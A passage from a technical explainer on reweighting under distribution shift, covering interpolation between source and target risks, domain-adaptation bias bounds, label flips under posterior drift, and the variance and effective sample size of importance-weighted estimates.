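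Between the endpoints, the geometric and harmonic means integrate to less than 1, so they are densities only up to a constant factor. This factor doesn't affect which model minimises the weighted loss, but it does matter if the objective also contains a regularisation penalty of fixed size. In the Gaussian example, the integrals at the half-way settings are 0.89 for flattening and 0.81 for relative weights, so the penalty has somewhat more influence than it would with mixed risks.

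The half-way settings in that example give these classifiers:

| Method | Effective frequency of class 1 | Cut-off | Source error | Target error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed risks, α = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.098 | 0.180 |
| Flattening, γ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.087 | 0.193 |
| Relative weights, η = 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.080 | 0.210 |

All three methods move the classifier along the same path. Under label shift with two classes, any weighting reduces to one number, the weight of class 1 relative to class 0, so the methods can differ only in how fast they move the cut-off. Flattening moves it at a constant rate, placing it at (1−γ) × 1.10. Setting α = 0.5 gives the same cut-off as γ ≈ 0.61 or η ≈ 0.26. A reported value of γ or η is therefore hard to interpret until it is converted to a common scale.

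With three classes, flattening the class frequencies and mixing the risks follow different paths. Suppose the class frequencies are 90%, 9% and 1% in the source and equal in the target. Flattening with γ = 0.5 gives effective frequencies of about 70%, 22% and 7%. Mixing the risks until the first class also reaches 70% gives about 70%, 17% and 12%. Mixing gives the rarest class more weight, and no α reproduces the flattened frequencies.

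Under covariate shift, the choice of route matters only if the model is misspecified. Take y = x² and a straight-line model again, and let the inputs be N(0, 1) in the source and N(2, 1) in the target. The best line for the source has a squared error of 2 on the source and 34 on the target, and for the target's best line the two numbers swap. Half-way along each route:

| Method | Best line | Squared error on source and on target |
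| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed risks, α = 0.5 | y = 2x + 1 | 6 |
| Flattening, γ = 0.5 | y = 2x | 7 |
| Relative weights, η = 0.5 | y = 2x − 0.41 | about 8 |

The flattened and relative versions are worse than the mixed one on both distributions. The flattened version uses the geometric mean of the two densities, which for N(0, 1) and N(2, 1) is proportional to N(1, 1) and so concentrates on the region between the two populations. The relative version uses the harmonic mean, which is narrower still. Both means are small wherever either density is small, so they give little weight to inputs that are common in one population and rare in the other. The mixture keeps substantial weight on these inputs, and no other model has lower risk than its minimiser on both distributions.

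Classifiers can show the same effect more strongly. Suppose a model has to make the same prediction for everyone. Groups A and C are always positive, and group B is always negative. The source is 5% A, 45% B and 50% C, and the target is 50% A, 45% B and 5% C. Predicting positive is wrong only for B, so its error is 45% on both distributions and mixing selects it at every α. Flattening with γ = 0.5 gives A and C weights of only about 0.16 each, while B keeps a weight of 0.45. It therefore selects the negative prediction, which is wrong 55% of the time on both distributions. Flattening selects this prediction for any γ between about 0.11 and 0.89, and relative weights select it for any η between about 0.03 and 0.97.

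These numbers are contrived, and differences in practice look much smaller.

Kimura and Hino fitted a straight line to noisy quadratic data over ten trials. The mean squared error was 160 without weights, 33.8 with full weights, 31.1 with flattening and 30.0 with relative weights, with standard deviations of about 3 for the last two. On five benchmark classification datasets, with each method's parameter tuned on the test data, the error rates of flattening and relative weighting differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Neither comparison includes separate results for mixed risks.

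Some methods combine two of the interpolations. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) trains classifiers from pairs of unlabelled datasets with known class proportions. Its objective is β times the target risk plus 1−β times the source risk, and the source risk already uses relative weights. The effective population is therefore a weighted arithmetic mean of the target and a harmonic mean of source and target, so β alone understates the target's influence on the objective. Dropping the weights while keeping the mixed risks lowered average accuracy in six of the paper's seven comparisons, by 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points.

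### Local votes under posterior drift

When the label probabilities themselves differ, the best prediction can reverse at some inputs and stay the same at others. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, give an exact rule for when this happens. They code the two labels as +1 and −1 and define the margin of a distribution at x as

m(x) = 2 P(y = +1 | x) − 1

The margin is positive if +1 is the more likely label, and its size reflects how one-sided the label is. The local vote is the density times the margin, s(x) = p(x) m(x). It equals the density of positive examples at x minus the density of negative ones. Since mixing two distributions adds their densities, it also adds their votes:

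s_α(x) = α s_T(x) + (1−α) s_S(x)

The Bayes classifier for the mixture predicts the sign of this sum.

In Chen and Feng's example, the target vote at some input is 0.2 and the source vote is −0.3. With a source weight of u = 1−α, the mixture's vote is 0.2(1−u) − 0.3u = 0.2 − 0.5u. The mixture predicts +1, as the target does, when u is below 0.4, or equivalently when α is above 0.6. The votes cancel at u = 0.4, and the mixture predicts −1 when u is larger.

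In general, if the votes have opposite signs and r = |s_S| / |s_T| is the ratio of their sizes, the label flips at the critical source weight

u_c = 1 / (1 + r)

Here r = 1.5, which gives 0.4. Written out in full, the rule is that the mixture reverses the target's label exactly when

[(1−α)/α] × [p_S(x)/p_T(x)] × [|m_S(x)|/|m_T(x)|] > 1

The first factor, the ratio of source weight to target weight, is the same at every input, but the density ratio and the margin ratio vary. The source can therefore determine the label at an input even when its total weight is smaller than the target's. For example, if the source weight is 1/3, the source density is three times the target's, and the margins are opposite and equal in size, the product is ½ × 3 × 1 = 1.5, so the classifier takes the source's label. Keeping the target's label there would require a source weight below 1/4. But α is the same for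 all inputs, so lowering the source weight to keep the target's label at this input also reduces the source's contribution where its labels are right.

If the votes at an input have the same sign, the label there is the same for every α. Under pure covariate shift the margins are equal, so the votes never conflict, which agrees with the earlier result for classifiers of unrestricted form. A restricted classifier can't choose its label separately at each input. If f(x) is its prediction, +1 or −1, its error is ½ − ½ Σ f(x) s(x), so the best permitted classifier has the largest sum Σ f(x) s(x), which measures its total agreement with the votes. In the three-point example no vote changes sign, but their sizes change enough to change which classifier has the largest sum.

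The rule holds however the source and target are related, so it also covers the Gaussian label-shift example. At x = 0.42 the two votes are equal in size and opposite in sign, so r = 1 and the critical source weight is 0.5, as in the table. Because r varies with the score, each score flips at its own α and the cut-off moves smoothly.

If r is the same everywhere, all the classifier's labels flip at the same source weight. Chen and Feng consider a source with the same input distribution as the target and margins that are half as large and opposite in sign, m_S = −m_T/2. Then r = ½ at every input, and the labels flip at a source weight of 2/3. Pooling all the examples gives the source a weight of m/(n+m), which reaches 2/3 when there are twice as many source examples as target ones. With 50 target examples and 1,000 source examples, the source weight would be about 0.95, and the ideal classifier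 for the pooled data would predict the less likely target label at every input. More source data would raise that weight further. Such flips add more target risk when the affected inputs are common in the target and have large margins there.

These flips occur only if the objective includes labelled target data. Suppose instead that only source examples have labels, and we weight them by w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) on the mistaken assumption of covariate shift. The vote at x becomes (1−α+αw(x)) p_S(x) m_S(x), which has the same sign as the source's margin at every α. An unrestricted classifier trained this way keeps predicting the label that is more likely in the source, even at α = 1, wherever posterior drift has made the other label more likely in the target.

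## How is the bias of a partly reweighted objective measured?

For any α below 1, training minimises something other than the target risk. For a fixed model f, the difference follows from the definition of R_α:

R_α(f) − R_T(f) = (1−α) [R_S(f) − R_T(f)]

This is the bias of the mixed objective at f, for any loss and any kind of shift. It can affect which model minimises the objective only if it differs between models, because adding a constant to an objective doesn't move its minimiser. In the Gaussian label-shift example, the source's best cut-off has an error of 0.070 on the source and 0.279 on the target, so at α = 0.5 its mixed error is about 0.10 below its target error. The target's best cut-off has an error of 0.159 on both, so its bias is zero. The mixed objective therefore gives the source's cut-off an advantage of about 0.10 relative to the target risk.

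Labelled target examples held out from training allow a direct estimate of the bias. With 100 such examples and a true target error of 30%, the estimate of R_T(f) has a standard error of about 0.046. At α = 0.5, the standard error of the estimated bias is half that, provided the source sample is large enough that the error in estimating R_S is negligible. Without target labels, R_T(f) is unknown, and the classical approach is to bound the gap between R_S and R_T for every classifier in the class at once.

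### The HΔH-divergence bound

A crude bound uses the largest difference between the probabilities that source and target assign to any set of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues avoid this distance for two reasons. No finite sample is enough to estimate it for arbitrary distributions, and it includes differences that can't affect any classifier in the class. They consider only the sets of inputs on which two classifiers from the class H disagree. HΔH is the collection of these disagreements, and the HΔH-divergence is

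d = 2 × max over f, g in H of |P_S(f(x) ≠ g(x)) − P_T(f(x) ≠ g(x))|

The two distances can be very different. Suppose the source inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 99 and the target inputs are the even numbers from 2 to 100, all equally likely. The distributions have no inputs in common, so importance weighting is impossible. But two threshold classifiers disagree only on an interval, and every interval contains nearly the same share of each distribution, so d is only 0.04 out of a possible 2.

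The other ingredient is the joint error λ, the lowest total error that a single classifier can achieve on the two distributions:

λ = min over f in H of [R_S(f) + R_T(f)]

Let f* be the classifier that achieves it. Under the zero-one loss, the source error of f and the probability that f disagrees with f* on source inputs differ by at most R_S(f*), because they can differ only through inputs that f* gets wrong. The same is true on the target, with R_T(f*). The two disagreement probabilities differ by at most d/2, by the definition of d. Adding the three differences gives

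|R_S(f) − R_T(f)| ≤ R_S(f*) + d/2 + R_T(f*) = d/2 + λ

and multiplying by 1−α bounds the bias:

|R_α(f) − R_T(f)| ≤ (1−α)(d/2 + λ)

This holds for each classifier separately. The excess target risk of the trained classifier involves two of them, the minimiser f_α of the mixed risk and the minimiser f_T of the target risk, so the bound enters twice:

R_T(f_α) ≤ R_α(f_α) + (1−α)(d/2 + λ)

≤ R_α(f_T) + (1−α)(d/2 + λ)

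≤ R_T(f_T) + 2(1−α)(d/2 + λ)

The middle step uses only the fact that f_α has the lowest mixed risk. With finite samples, further terms for sampling error appear.

The doubling is sometimes unavoidable. In the original three-point example, the best source classifier and the best target classifier both have a mixed error of 0.35 at α = 0.5. Their target errors are 0.5 and 0.2, so their biases are −0.15 and +0.15. Choosing the first classifier instead of the second raises target error by 0.3, exactly twice the magnitude of either bias.

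The sum d/2 + λ is much less accurate here. The largest gap between source and target error for any of the four classifiers is 0.3, and d/2 is also 0.3. But the sum of source and target error is at least 0.7 for every classifier, so λ = 0.7 and the bound on the gap is 1.0. At α = 0.5 the bound on excess target error is also 1.0, which any classifier satisfies.

### What unlabelled data can settle

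Both risks depend on labels, but the divergence depends only on inputs. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the class contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, the estimate is

2 × [1 − (error rate on source inputs + error rate on target inputs)]

for the best such classifier. Guessing gives error rates that add up to 1 and an estimate of 0, and perfect separation gives 2. For the network that identified the hospital from an X-ray, the error rates were about 0.05% and 0.02%, so the estimate is about 1.998. If the networks that diagnose pneumonia can draw the same distinctions, d/2 is almost 1 and the bound is uninformative unless α is close to 1.

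A trained domain classifier also gives only a lower bound on d, while the theorem needs an upper bound. This is because the search should cover every disagreement in HΔH, which is a larger collection than H, and finding the best classifier is intractable even for linear models.

Sampling error is a further difficulty. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, with linear classifiers that used 1,600 words and word pairs to judge whether a review was positive. These classifiers have a VC dimension (a standard measure of how rich a class is) of 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each product category, the theorem's allowance for sampling error in the divergence term is about 9.7, although d/2 can't exceed 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews from each category. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data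 for meaningful numerical bounds, and they left this allowance out. Even with their rougher estimate, source categories with a larger estimated distance from the target, clothing reviews, gave higher target errors.

No amount of unlabelled data determines λ. Two targets with identical inputs and opposite labels produce the same unlabelled data, but a classifier's error rates on them add up to 1, so it must be wrong at least half the time on one of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from this kind of argument that no learner with only source labels can guarantee a low error on both. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need the source. They left λ out of their experiments on product reviews, reasoning that one classifier, which raises the score for positive words and lowers it for negative ones,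 probably works for every product.

The omission can be risky when training minimises d. In domain-adversarial learning, a network learns a representation of the inputs from which a second network can't tell source from target. Mapping every input to the same point achieves this perfectly, but it allows only constant predictions, so λ is 1 if the classes are balanced. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) marks which published bounds contain a term that one can't estimate from the available data. Most of the bounds based on a distance between source and target contain such a term.

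### Other losses

The HΔH-divergence is specific to classification error. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the idea to a general loss L by replacing the probability that two models disagree with the average loss between their predictions. Their discrepancy distance is

disc(S, T) = max over f, g in H of |E_S[L(f(x), g(x))] − E_T[L(f(x), g(x))]|

For the zero-one loss, the discrepancy equals d/2. For squared error and models of the form f(x) = wx, with w between −1 and 1, it is 4 |E_S[x²] − E_T[x²]|, because two slopes differ by at most 2. Between inputs from N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), it is 16. Between N(0, 1) and a coin flip that gives −1 or +1, it is 0, because both have a mean square of 1. The discrepancy can thus be zero for very different distributions if the average squared difference between any two models' predictions is the same under both. For bounded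 losses, Mansour and colleagues also show how to estimate the discrepancy from finite unlabelled samples.

Their main bound assumes a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality, as absolute error and the zero-one loss do and squared error and cross-entropy do not. It carries over to mixtures easily, since the discrepancy between the mixture and the target is (1−α) disc(S, T). Going from f_α to f_T by the triangle inequality and then replacing the target average with the mixture average gives

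R_T(f_α) − R_T(f_T) ≤ (1−α) disc(S, T) + E_α[L(f_α(x), f_T(x))]

where E_α is the average over the mixture. The last term measures how differently the two best models predict. Like λ, it depends on target labels, but it is zero if the two models are the same, whereas λ also includes error that no model can avoid.

For squared error, Mansour and colleagues prove separate guarantees for kernel ridge regression. When the labelling rule is the same in both distributions and the hypothesis class contains it, changing the training distribution changes the loss at any input by at most a constant times the square root of the ratio of the discrepancy to the regularisation strength. For a mixture, this bound is proportional to √(1−α), so at α = 0.75 it is half its value at α = 0.

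### Why worst-case distances can be loose

Both distances take a maximum over all pairs of models, including pairs that training would never return, so they can be positive even when reweighting has nothing to correct. In the variant of the three-point example with target probabilities of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.65, predicting + only for C is best for both distributions, so the excess target risk of the mixture's minimiser is zero at every α. But the discrepancy is 0.35, because two of the classifiers disagree on exactly A and B, which together have probability 0.7 in the source and 0.35 in the target. The discrepancy bound on the excess is 0.35(1−α), and the HΔH bound is 1.3(1−α) because λ is 0.3.

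Label noise makes the HΔH bound even looser. If source and target are identical and the best classifier has an error of 20%, then d = 0 but λ = 0.4, so at α = 0.5 the bound allows a bias of 0.2 even though the true bias is zero. Mansour and colleagues note that their bound is never larger than the HΔH bound when the two distributions share a best model, though in general either can be smaller.

Rosenfeld and Garg proposed a more recent approach in 2023, and *ODD* (2025) builds on it. The approach fixes the trained classifier f and searches for a second classifier that agrees with f as much as possible on source inputs and disagrees with it as much as possible on target inputs. The target disagreement rate minus the source disagreement rate, added to the source error, bounds the target error, provided that the true labelling doesn't give a larger difference. *ODD* treats this as a reasonable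 assumption, but it can fail if the class of classifiers is too small. In the original three-point example, let f be the source's best classifier, with an error of 0.2. No other threshold disagrees with f more on the target than on the source, so the estimated bound is 0.2, but the true target error is 0.5. The search misses the true labelling because that labelling needs two thresholds.

### Converting excess risk on the mixture into excess risk on the target

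One can also ask how much a given mistake adds to each of the two risks. If one model f* minimises both risks, the answer takes one line:

R_α(f) − R_α(f*) = (1−α) [R_S(f) − R_S(f*)] + α [R_T(f) − R_T(f*)]

Neither bracket can be negative, so a model with excess risk t on the mixture has excess risk at most t/α on the target. This bound requires no distance estimate and goes to zero as the model approaches the mixture's optimum.

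When there is no shared optimum, the conversion needs more detail. In a simple version from *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026), a source-trained classifier's excess target error is at most a constant times its excess source error, plus ε. Here ε is the target probability of the inputs where the source is an unreliable guide. Chen and Feng derive the exact relation for mixtures.

The analysis uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y g(x)), the loss behind support vector machines, where y is +1 or −1 and the score g(x) lies between −1 and +1. The average hinge loss at an input is 1 − m(x) g(x), where m is the margin, so the best score is the sign of the margin. Any other score adds |s(x)| × |g(x) − sign m(x)| to the excess risk relative to the Bayes classifier, where s is the local vote. A fully confident wrong label therefore adds 2|s(x)|, twice what it adds to the excess error rate, so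 a bound on the excess hinge risk also bounds the excess error rate.

Define the retained vote at x as the mixture's vote divided by the target's:

Q(x) = s_α(x) / s_T(x) = α + (1−α) s_S(x) / s_T(x)

If Q(x) is positive, the mixture and target favour the same label, and a mistake that adds one unit of excess risk on the mixture adds 1/Q(x) units on the target. Chen and Feng call this ratio the local multiplier. If Q(x) is zero, the mixture favours neither label, and if Q(x) is negative, it favours the opposite label from the target. In both cases, a predictor can give the wrong label for the target without any excess risk on the mixture. The flip cost is the total excess target risk from these inputs, 2 Σ |s_T(x)| over all x with Q(x) ≤ 0. It remains even when the mixture is learned perfectly. At α = 0, it must also include target inputs where the source favours neither label, either because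 they never occur in the source or because their source labels are evenly split.

Let Ψ_α(t) be the largest target excess that any predictor can have if its mixture excess is at most t. To compute it, we start with the flip cost, which adds no mixture excess. We then place mistakes at the inputs with the largest multiplier, because each unit of mixture excess adds the most target excess there. Mistakes at an input x can add at most 2|s_α(x)| to the mixture excess. Once they reach that limit, we move to the input with the next largest multiplier.

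Chen and Feng work through a case with three inputs and α = 0.5. Every target label is positive, and each input has probability 1/3 in the target. The source probabilities are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, and the source labels are negative at the first two inputs and positive at the third.

| Input | Target vote | Source vote | Mixture vote | Retained vote Q | Multiplier | Budget it can absorb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
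| First | 1/3 | −1/2 | −1/12 | −1/4 | none (flipped) | 0 |
| Second | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/6 |
| Third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

A wrong label at any one input adds 2/3 to the target excess, so the curve starts at 2/3 when the budget t is 0. It rises with slope 4 to 4/3 at t = 1/6, then with slope 1 to 2 at t = 5/6, where every prediction is wrong. No guarantee based on mixture excess alone can be lower, because at every t some predictor reaches the curve.

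The flip adds 1/3 to the error rate, because the mixture's Bayes classifier gets the first input wrong and the others right. For the same case with an unrestricted classifier, the HΔH bound has d/2 = 1/6 and λ = 1/2, so it allows an excess error of 2/3, twice the actual value.

### Three regimes

The shape of the curve depends on how much of the target's vote the mixture retains.

- No opposition. The source and target votes never have opposite signs, so Q is at least α everywhere. The flip cost is zero and Ψ_α(t) ≤ t/α, as in the one-line argument above.
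- Opposition below the flip threshold. The source favours the other label at some inputs, but its weight is too small to change the mixture's label, and Q stays above some δ > 0. The flip cost is still zero, and Ψ_α(t) ≤ t/δ.
- Near cancellation. Q comes arbitrarily close to zero at some inputs, and some labels may have flipped. The multiplier then has no upper limit.

An unlimited multiplier does less harm when the inputs involved have little total vote in the target. Suppose that inputs with a positive Q below ε have a total target vote of at most cε^k. They then contribute at most 2cε^k to the target excess, and all other inputs where the label survives contribute at most t/ε. Choosing ε to balance these two limits bounds the target excess by the flip cost plus a constant times t^(k/(k+1)). With k = 1, making the mixture excess 100 times smaller makes the second term of this bound only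 10 times smaller and leaves the flip cost unchanged.

This regime is normal when the source's class boundary lies at an angle to the target's. Chen and Feng analyse inputs spread evenly over a ball, with both boundaries passing through the centre. Any nonzero angle between the boundaries makes the multiplier unbounded. But if the mixture's boundary is at an angle θ to the target's, the mixture's Bayes classifier has an excess target error of only (1−cos θ)/2 times the largest possible, which is about 0.8% at 10 degrees and 15% at 45 degrees.

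There is also a bound that stays finite in every regime. It consists of t/α plus

(2/α) Σ min{α |s_T(x)|, (1−α) |s_S(x)|}

where the sum runs over the inputs at which the two votes have opposite signs. In the three-input case it equals 2t + 1, which touches the exact curve at t = 1/6 and lies above it elsewhere.

### The same mixture excess can be worth very different amounts

Two mixtures can have the same Bayes classifier as the target and still give very different guarantees, because a mistake adds more to the excess where the labels are more one-sided. In Chen and Feng's example, the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 in both the source and the target, the target's margin is x/4, and α = 0.5. One source has a margin of 3x/4, which has the same sign as the target's and is three times as large. The other has a margin of −x/8, which has the opposite sign and is half as large, too weak to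 change the mixture's Bayes classifier at this α. The retained vote is 2 everywhere with the first source and 1/4 everywhere with the second. A mixture excess of 0.05 therefore guarantees a target excess of at most 0.05/2 = 0.025 with the first source and 0.05/(1/4) = 0.20 with the second.

These guarantees differ by a factor of eight, and the second is close to 0.25, the largest excess possible. Chen and Feng compare both with a bound of 0.10 for training on target data alone. By that comparison, the first source helps and the second does harm. They chose the budgets of 0.05 and 0.10 for illustration, and in practice the two mixtures would probably not be equally easy to learn. The harm also depends on the second source's opposite labels. A source with the same Bayes classifier as the target could not raise the guarantee above 0.05/α = 0.10.

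With the opposing source, lowering α raises the multiplier from 2 at α = 2/3 to 4 at α = 0.5 and 10 at α = 0.4, but no labels flip until α reaches 1/3.

Chen and Feng observed a similar pattern in simulations with a spiral class boundary, rotating the source's spiral away from the target's. With 50 target examples, 1,000 source examples and α = 0.5, the fitted classifier could stay accurate on the mixture while its excess risk on the target grew. Both its actual target excess risk and the value of the conversion curve rose above the excess risk from target-only training somewhere between 60 and 90 degrees. At 180 degrees the source and target labels cancelled exactly, so every predictor had zero excess risk on the mixture.

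### Pure covariate shift

Under covariate shift the margins are equal, so the ratio of the votes is just the ratio of the densities. The multiplier becomes

1/Q(x) = 1 / [α + (1−α) p_S(x)/p_T(x)]

The density ratio can't be negative, so the multiplier is at most 1/α, and there is no flip cost. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by p_T(x) shows that the multiplier equals the target density divided by the mixture density, which is the relative weight with a target share of α.

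At α = 0 the multiplier is the importance weight p_T(x)/p_S(x), which has no upper limit. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) derives the corresponding bound for squared error, in which the excess target risk is at most the largest density ratio times the excess source risk. A small target weight greatly reduces the multiplier. For an input 100 times as common in the target as in the source, it falls from 100 at α = 0 to about 50 at α = 0.01, 9 at α = 0.1, and 2 at α = 0.5.

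Covariate shift can still cause bias if the model is misspecified, because the mixture excess relative to the Bayes classifier then never reaches zero. This happens in the original three-point example. At α = 0.4, the best single threshold gets only A wrong, for a mixture error of 0.32. Point A has probability 0.32 in the mixture and 0.5 in the target, so its multiplier is about 1.56, the largest of the three. The mixture error therefore converts to 0.5, which is this classifier's target error. At α = 0.6, the best threshold gets only B wrong, and the mixture error is again 0.32. This now converts to 0.42, because A still has the largest multiplier, but the classifier's actual target error is 0.2. The curve is exact for the worst predictor with a given mixture excess, but it can be far too pessimistic for the predictor that training returns.

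### Which results bound the bias and which compute it

Only the opening identity gives the bias of a particular model. The conversion curve gives an exact worst case, and the other results are upper bounds.

| Result | What it gives | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1−α) times the gap between the risks | Exact bias for one model | That model's source and target risks, so target labels |
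| HΔH-divergence bound | Upper bound on the bias of every classifier in the class | Unlabelled inputs for d, target labels for λ |
| Discrepancy bound | Upper bound on excess target risk | Unlabelled inputs for the discrepancy, target labels for the distance between the best models |
| Conversion curve | Exact largest target excess for a given mixture excess | The densities and label probabilities of both distributions |
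| Factor of 1/α | Upper bound on target excess for a given mixture excess | An assumption that source and target share an optimum |

Chen and Feng could calculate their curve in the simulations because they had designed both distributions. In an application, the local votes are unknown. They are hardest to estimate usefully where they nearly cancel, because a small error in Q there changes 1/Q a lot. Chen and Feng suggest estimating a straight-line bound with a fixed slope instead, which would not require an accurate multiplier at every input, but they leave this as an open problem.

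## What does heavy reweighting cost when data are finite?

Raising α reduces the bias toward the source but makes the training objective noisier, because a few source examples then supply a large share of the weighted average. This happens even when we know every weight exactly, as the calculations below assume.

### The variance of a weighted average

Take a fixed model f and m independent source examples. The weighted average (1/m) Σ w_i ℓ_i has the target risk as its expected value, and its variance is

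(1/m) (E_S[w²ℓ²] − R_T(f)²) = (1/m) (E_T[wℓ²] − R_T(f)²)

*Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation under Sample Selection Bias* (Kouw, Krijthe and Loog, 2017) compares the reweighted average with an average over m labelled target examples, which has variance (1/m) (E_T[ℓ²] − R_T(f)²). The variance of the reweighted average differs only by the factor w inside the expectation. Reweighting is therefore noisy when a model's losses occur where the weights are large, but it can be more precise than using target data when they occur where the weights are small.

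In the original three-point example, the weights are 2.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 1 for C. For the classifier that gets only A wrong, the variance is higher with weighted source data (1.00/m) than with target data (0.25/m). For the classifier that gets only B wrong, the variance is lower with weighted source data (0.04/m) than with target data (0.16/m).

If the loss never exceeds 1, E_S[w²ℓ²] is at most E_S[w²], so the second moment of the weights bounds the variance for every model. This second moment equals both 1 + Var_S(w) and E_T[w], the average weight of a target example. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and larger otherwise. In the three-point example it is 1.63. For the two hospitals, if they differed only by label shift, it would be 0.342²/0.012 + 0.658²/0.988, or about 10.2.

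### Effective sample size

People usually summarise the loss of precision with the effective sample size,

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Ten examples, nine with a weight of 0.5 and one with a weight of 5.5, have an effective sample size of 10²/32.5, or about 3.1. For a large sample of m examples, the effective sample size is roughly m/E_S[w²], so reweighting 1,000 NIH images to Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate would reduce it to about 98.

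Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to a comparison of two variances, one for a weighted average that divides by the sum of the weights and one for an average over target examples. Deriving the formula from this comparison requires several approximations, which remove the loss function. In the three-point example, by the formula, 100 source examples are worth 61 target examples for every classifier. With plain weighted averages, they are worth 25 for the classifier that gets A wrong and 400 for the one that gets B wrong. Dividing by the sum of the weights changes these figures to about 61 and 141.

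The formula's value is also always between 1 and the number of examples. As Elvira and colleagues point out, it therefore can't show when an estimate has infinite variance or is better than one from target sampling.

### Gaussian examples

Let the source inputs be N(0, 1) and the target inputs N(δ, 1). The weight is w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2), and averaging it over the target gives

E_S[w²] = exp(δ²)

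This is about 2.7 at δ = 1, 55 at δ = 2 and 8,100 at δ = 3. By the large-sample formula, 1,000 source examples are worth about 368, 18 and 0.12 target examples, respectively.

The weights are unbounded for any nonzero δ, but that isn't necessarily a problem. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives an example with means 0 and 0.05, where the weights' second moment is only 1.0025. The enormous weights occur at inputs that are extremely unlikely under both distributions.

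A source that is narrower than the target can be much worse. For a source N(0, σ²) and a target N(0, 1),

E_S[w²] = σ² / √(2σ² − 1)

if σ² is above ½, and it is infinite otherwise. At σ² = 0.75 it is only about 1.06. But there is a warning even here. By a result in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018), the k-th moment of these weights is finite only if k < 1/(1−σ²), which means k < 4 at σ² = 0.75. The fourth moment is infinite, so w² has infinite variance, and an effective sample size computed from data can be unreliable although the true second moment is close to 1.

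Second moments multiply across independent inputs. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same multiplication over the steps of a random process, where the second moment grows exponentially with the number of steps. With fifty independent inputs and σ² = 0.75 for each, the second moment is 1.0607 to the fiftieth power, or about 19. A thousand source examples are then worth about 53, compared with 943 for a single input. Small shifts in the mean also compound. If the mean of each of fifty inputs shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, the second moment is exp(4.5), or about 90.

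Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, proved that adding an input can never lower the second moment of the weights, whether or not the inputs are independent. Even an input unrelated to the label can make the weights more extreme, so they recommend selecting features before reweighting. However, dropping an input that does affect the label can turn covariate shift into posterior drift.

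### Why most estimates can be too low

The weighted average is correct on average over all possible samples, but most samples can give an estimate below the truth. Suppose a group of patients makes up 20% of the target and 0.2% of the source, so each patient in the group has a weight of 100. A classifier that is wrong for everyone in this group and nobody else has a target error of 0.20. A sample of 200 source examples has a 67% chance of containing nobody from the group, which gives an estimated error of zero. It has a 27% chance of containing one person from the group, which gives an estimate of 0.50, and a 6% chance of containing two or more, which gives an estimate of 1.00 or more.

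The effective sample size does not reveal the problem in the 67% of cases with nobody from the group. The weights in those cases are all equal, so the formula gives 200, while the true second moment of the weights implies about 10.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found the same problem with the variance estimated from the sample. In one of their examples, the source and target are distributions of the number of successes in 100 trials, with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, including sizes far too small for an accurate estimate. They suggest instead using the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over many simulated samples. But someone with a single training set can't redraw it, and in the example with 200 patients that share is usually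 0.5%.

Their main theorem shows that weighted estimates become accurate at a sample size of roughly exp(E_T[log w]), where the exponent is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the source. This is often far smaller than the sample size the variance suggests. For Gaussians with means δ apart, it is exp(δ²/2), the square root of the second moment, so at δ = 4 it is about 3,000 rather than 8.9 million. This figure is approximate, with an uncertainty of a factor of about exp(δ), or 55 at δ = 4, in either direction. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that when the second moment is infinite, the mean squared error is also infinite, but the average absolute error may still be moderate.

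*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rough threshold with an exact condition. For a classifier's errors, the ratio of the estimated target error to the true one converges to 1 if and only if the weight of a typical misclassified target example becomes negligible compared with m times the target error. In the example above, that weight is 100 and the target error is 0.20, so m must be well above 500.

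Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, measured the asymmetry of importance-weighted risk estimates for a fixed linear classifier with squared loss. The target inputs were N(0, 1), and the source inputs had a standard deviation of 0.75. They drew 10,000 data sets at each sample size. With two examples per data set, about twice as many estimates fell below the average as above it, because many small underestimates balanced a few large overestimates. As the sample size grew, the numbers of estimates below and above the average became equal.

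Kouw and Loog also used each data set to choose an adjustment to the classifier's slope. The best value was 0.28. With two examples, the chosen value was about 1 too high in the data sets with low risk estimates and about 2 too low in the others. With 32 or more examples, the choices in the two groups hardly differed. The simulations had only one input, and Kouw and Loog expect more inputs to require more data. They also expect the asymmetry to reverse if the source is wider than the target.

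### Learning bounds

Training compares many models on the same sample, so a guarantee has to hold for all of them at once. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) proves such guarantees when the weights are known and the losses lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose first that no weight exceeds M and that the class H contains a finite number |H| of models. With probability at least 1−τ, every model in the class satisfies

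R_T(f) ≤ weighted average loss + 2ML/(3m) + √(2 E_S[w²] L/m), where L = log(|H|/τ)

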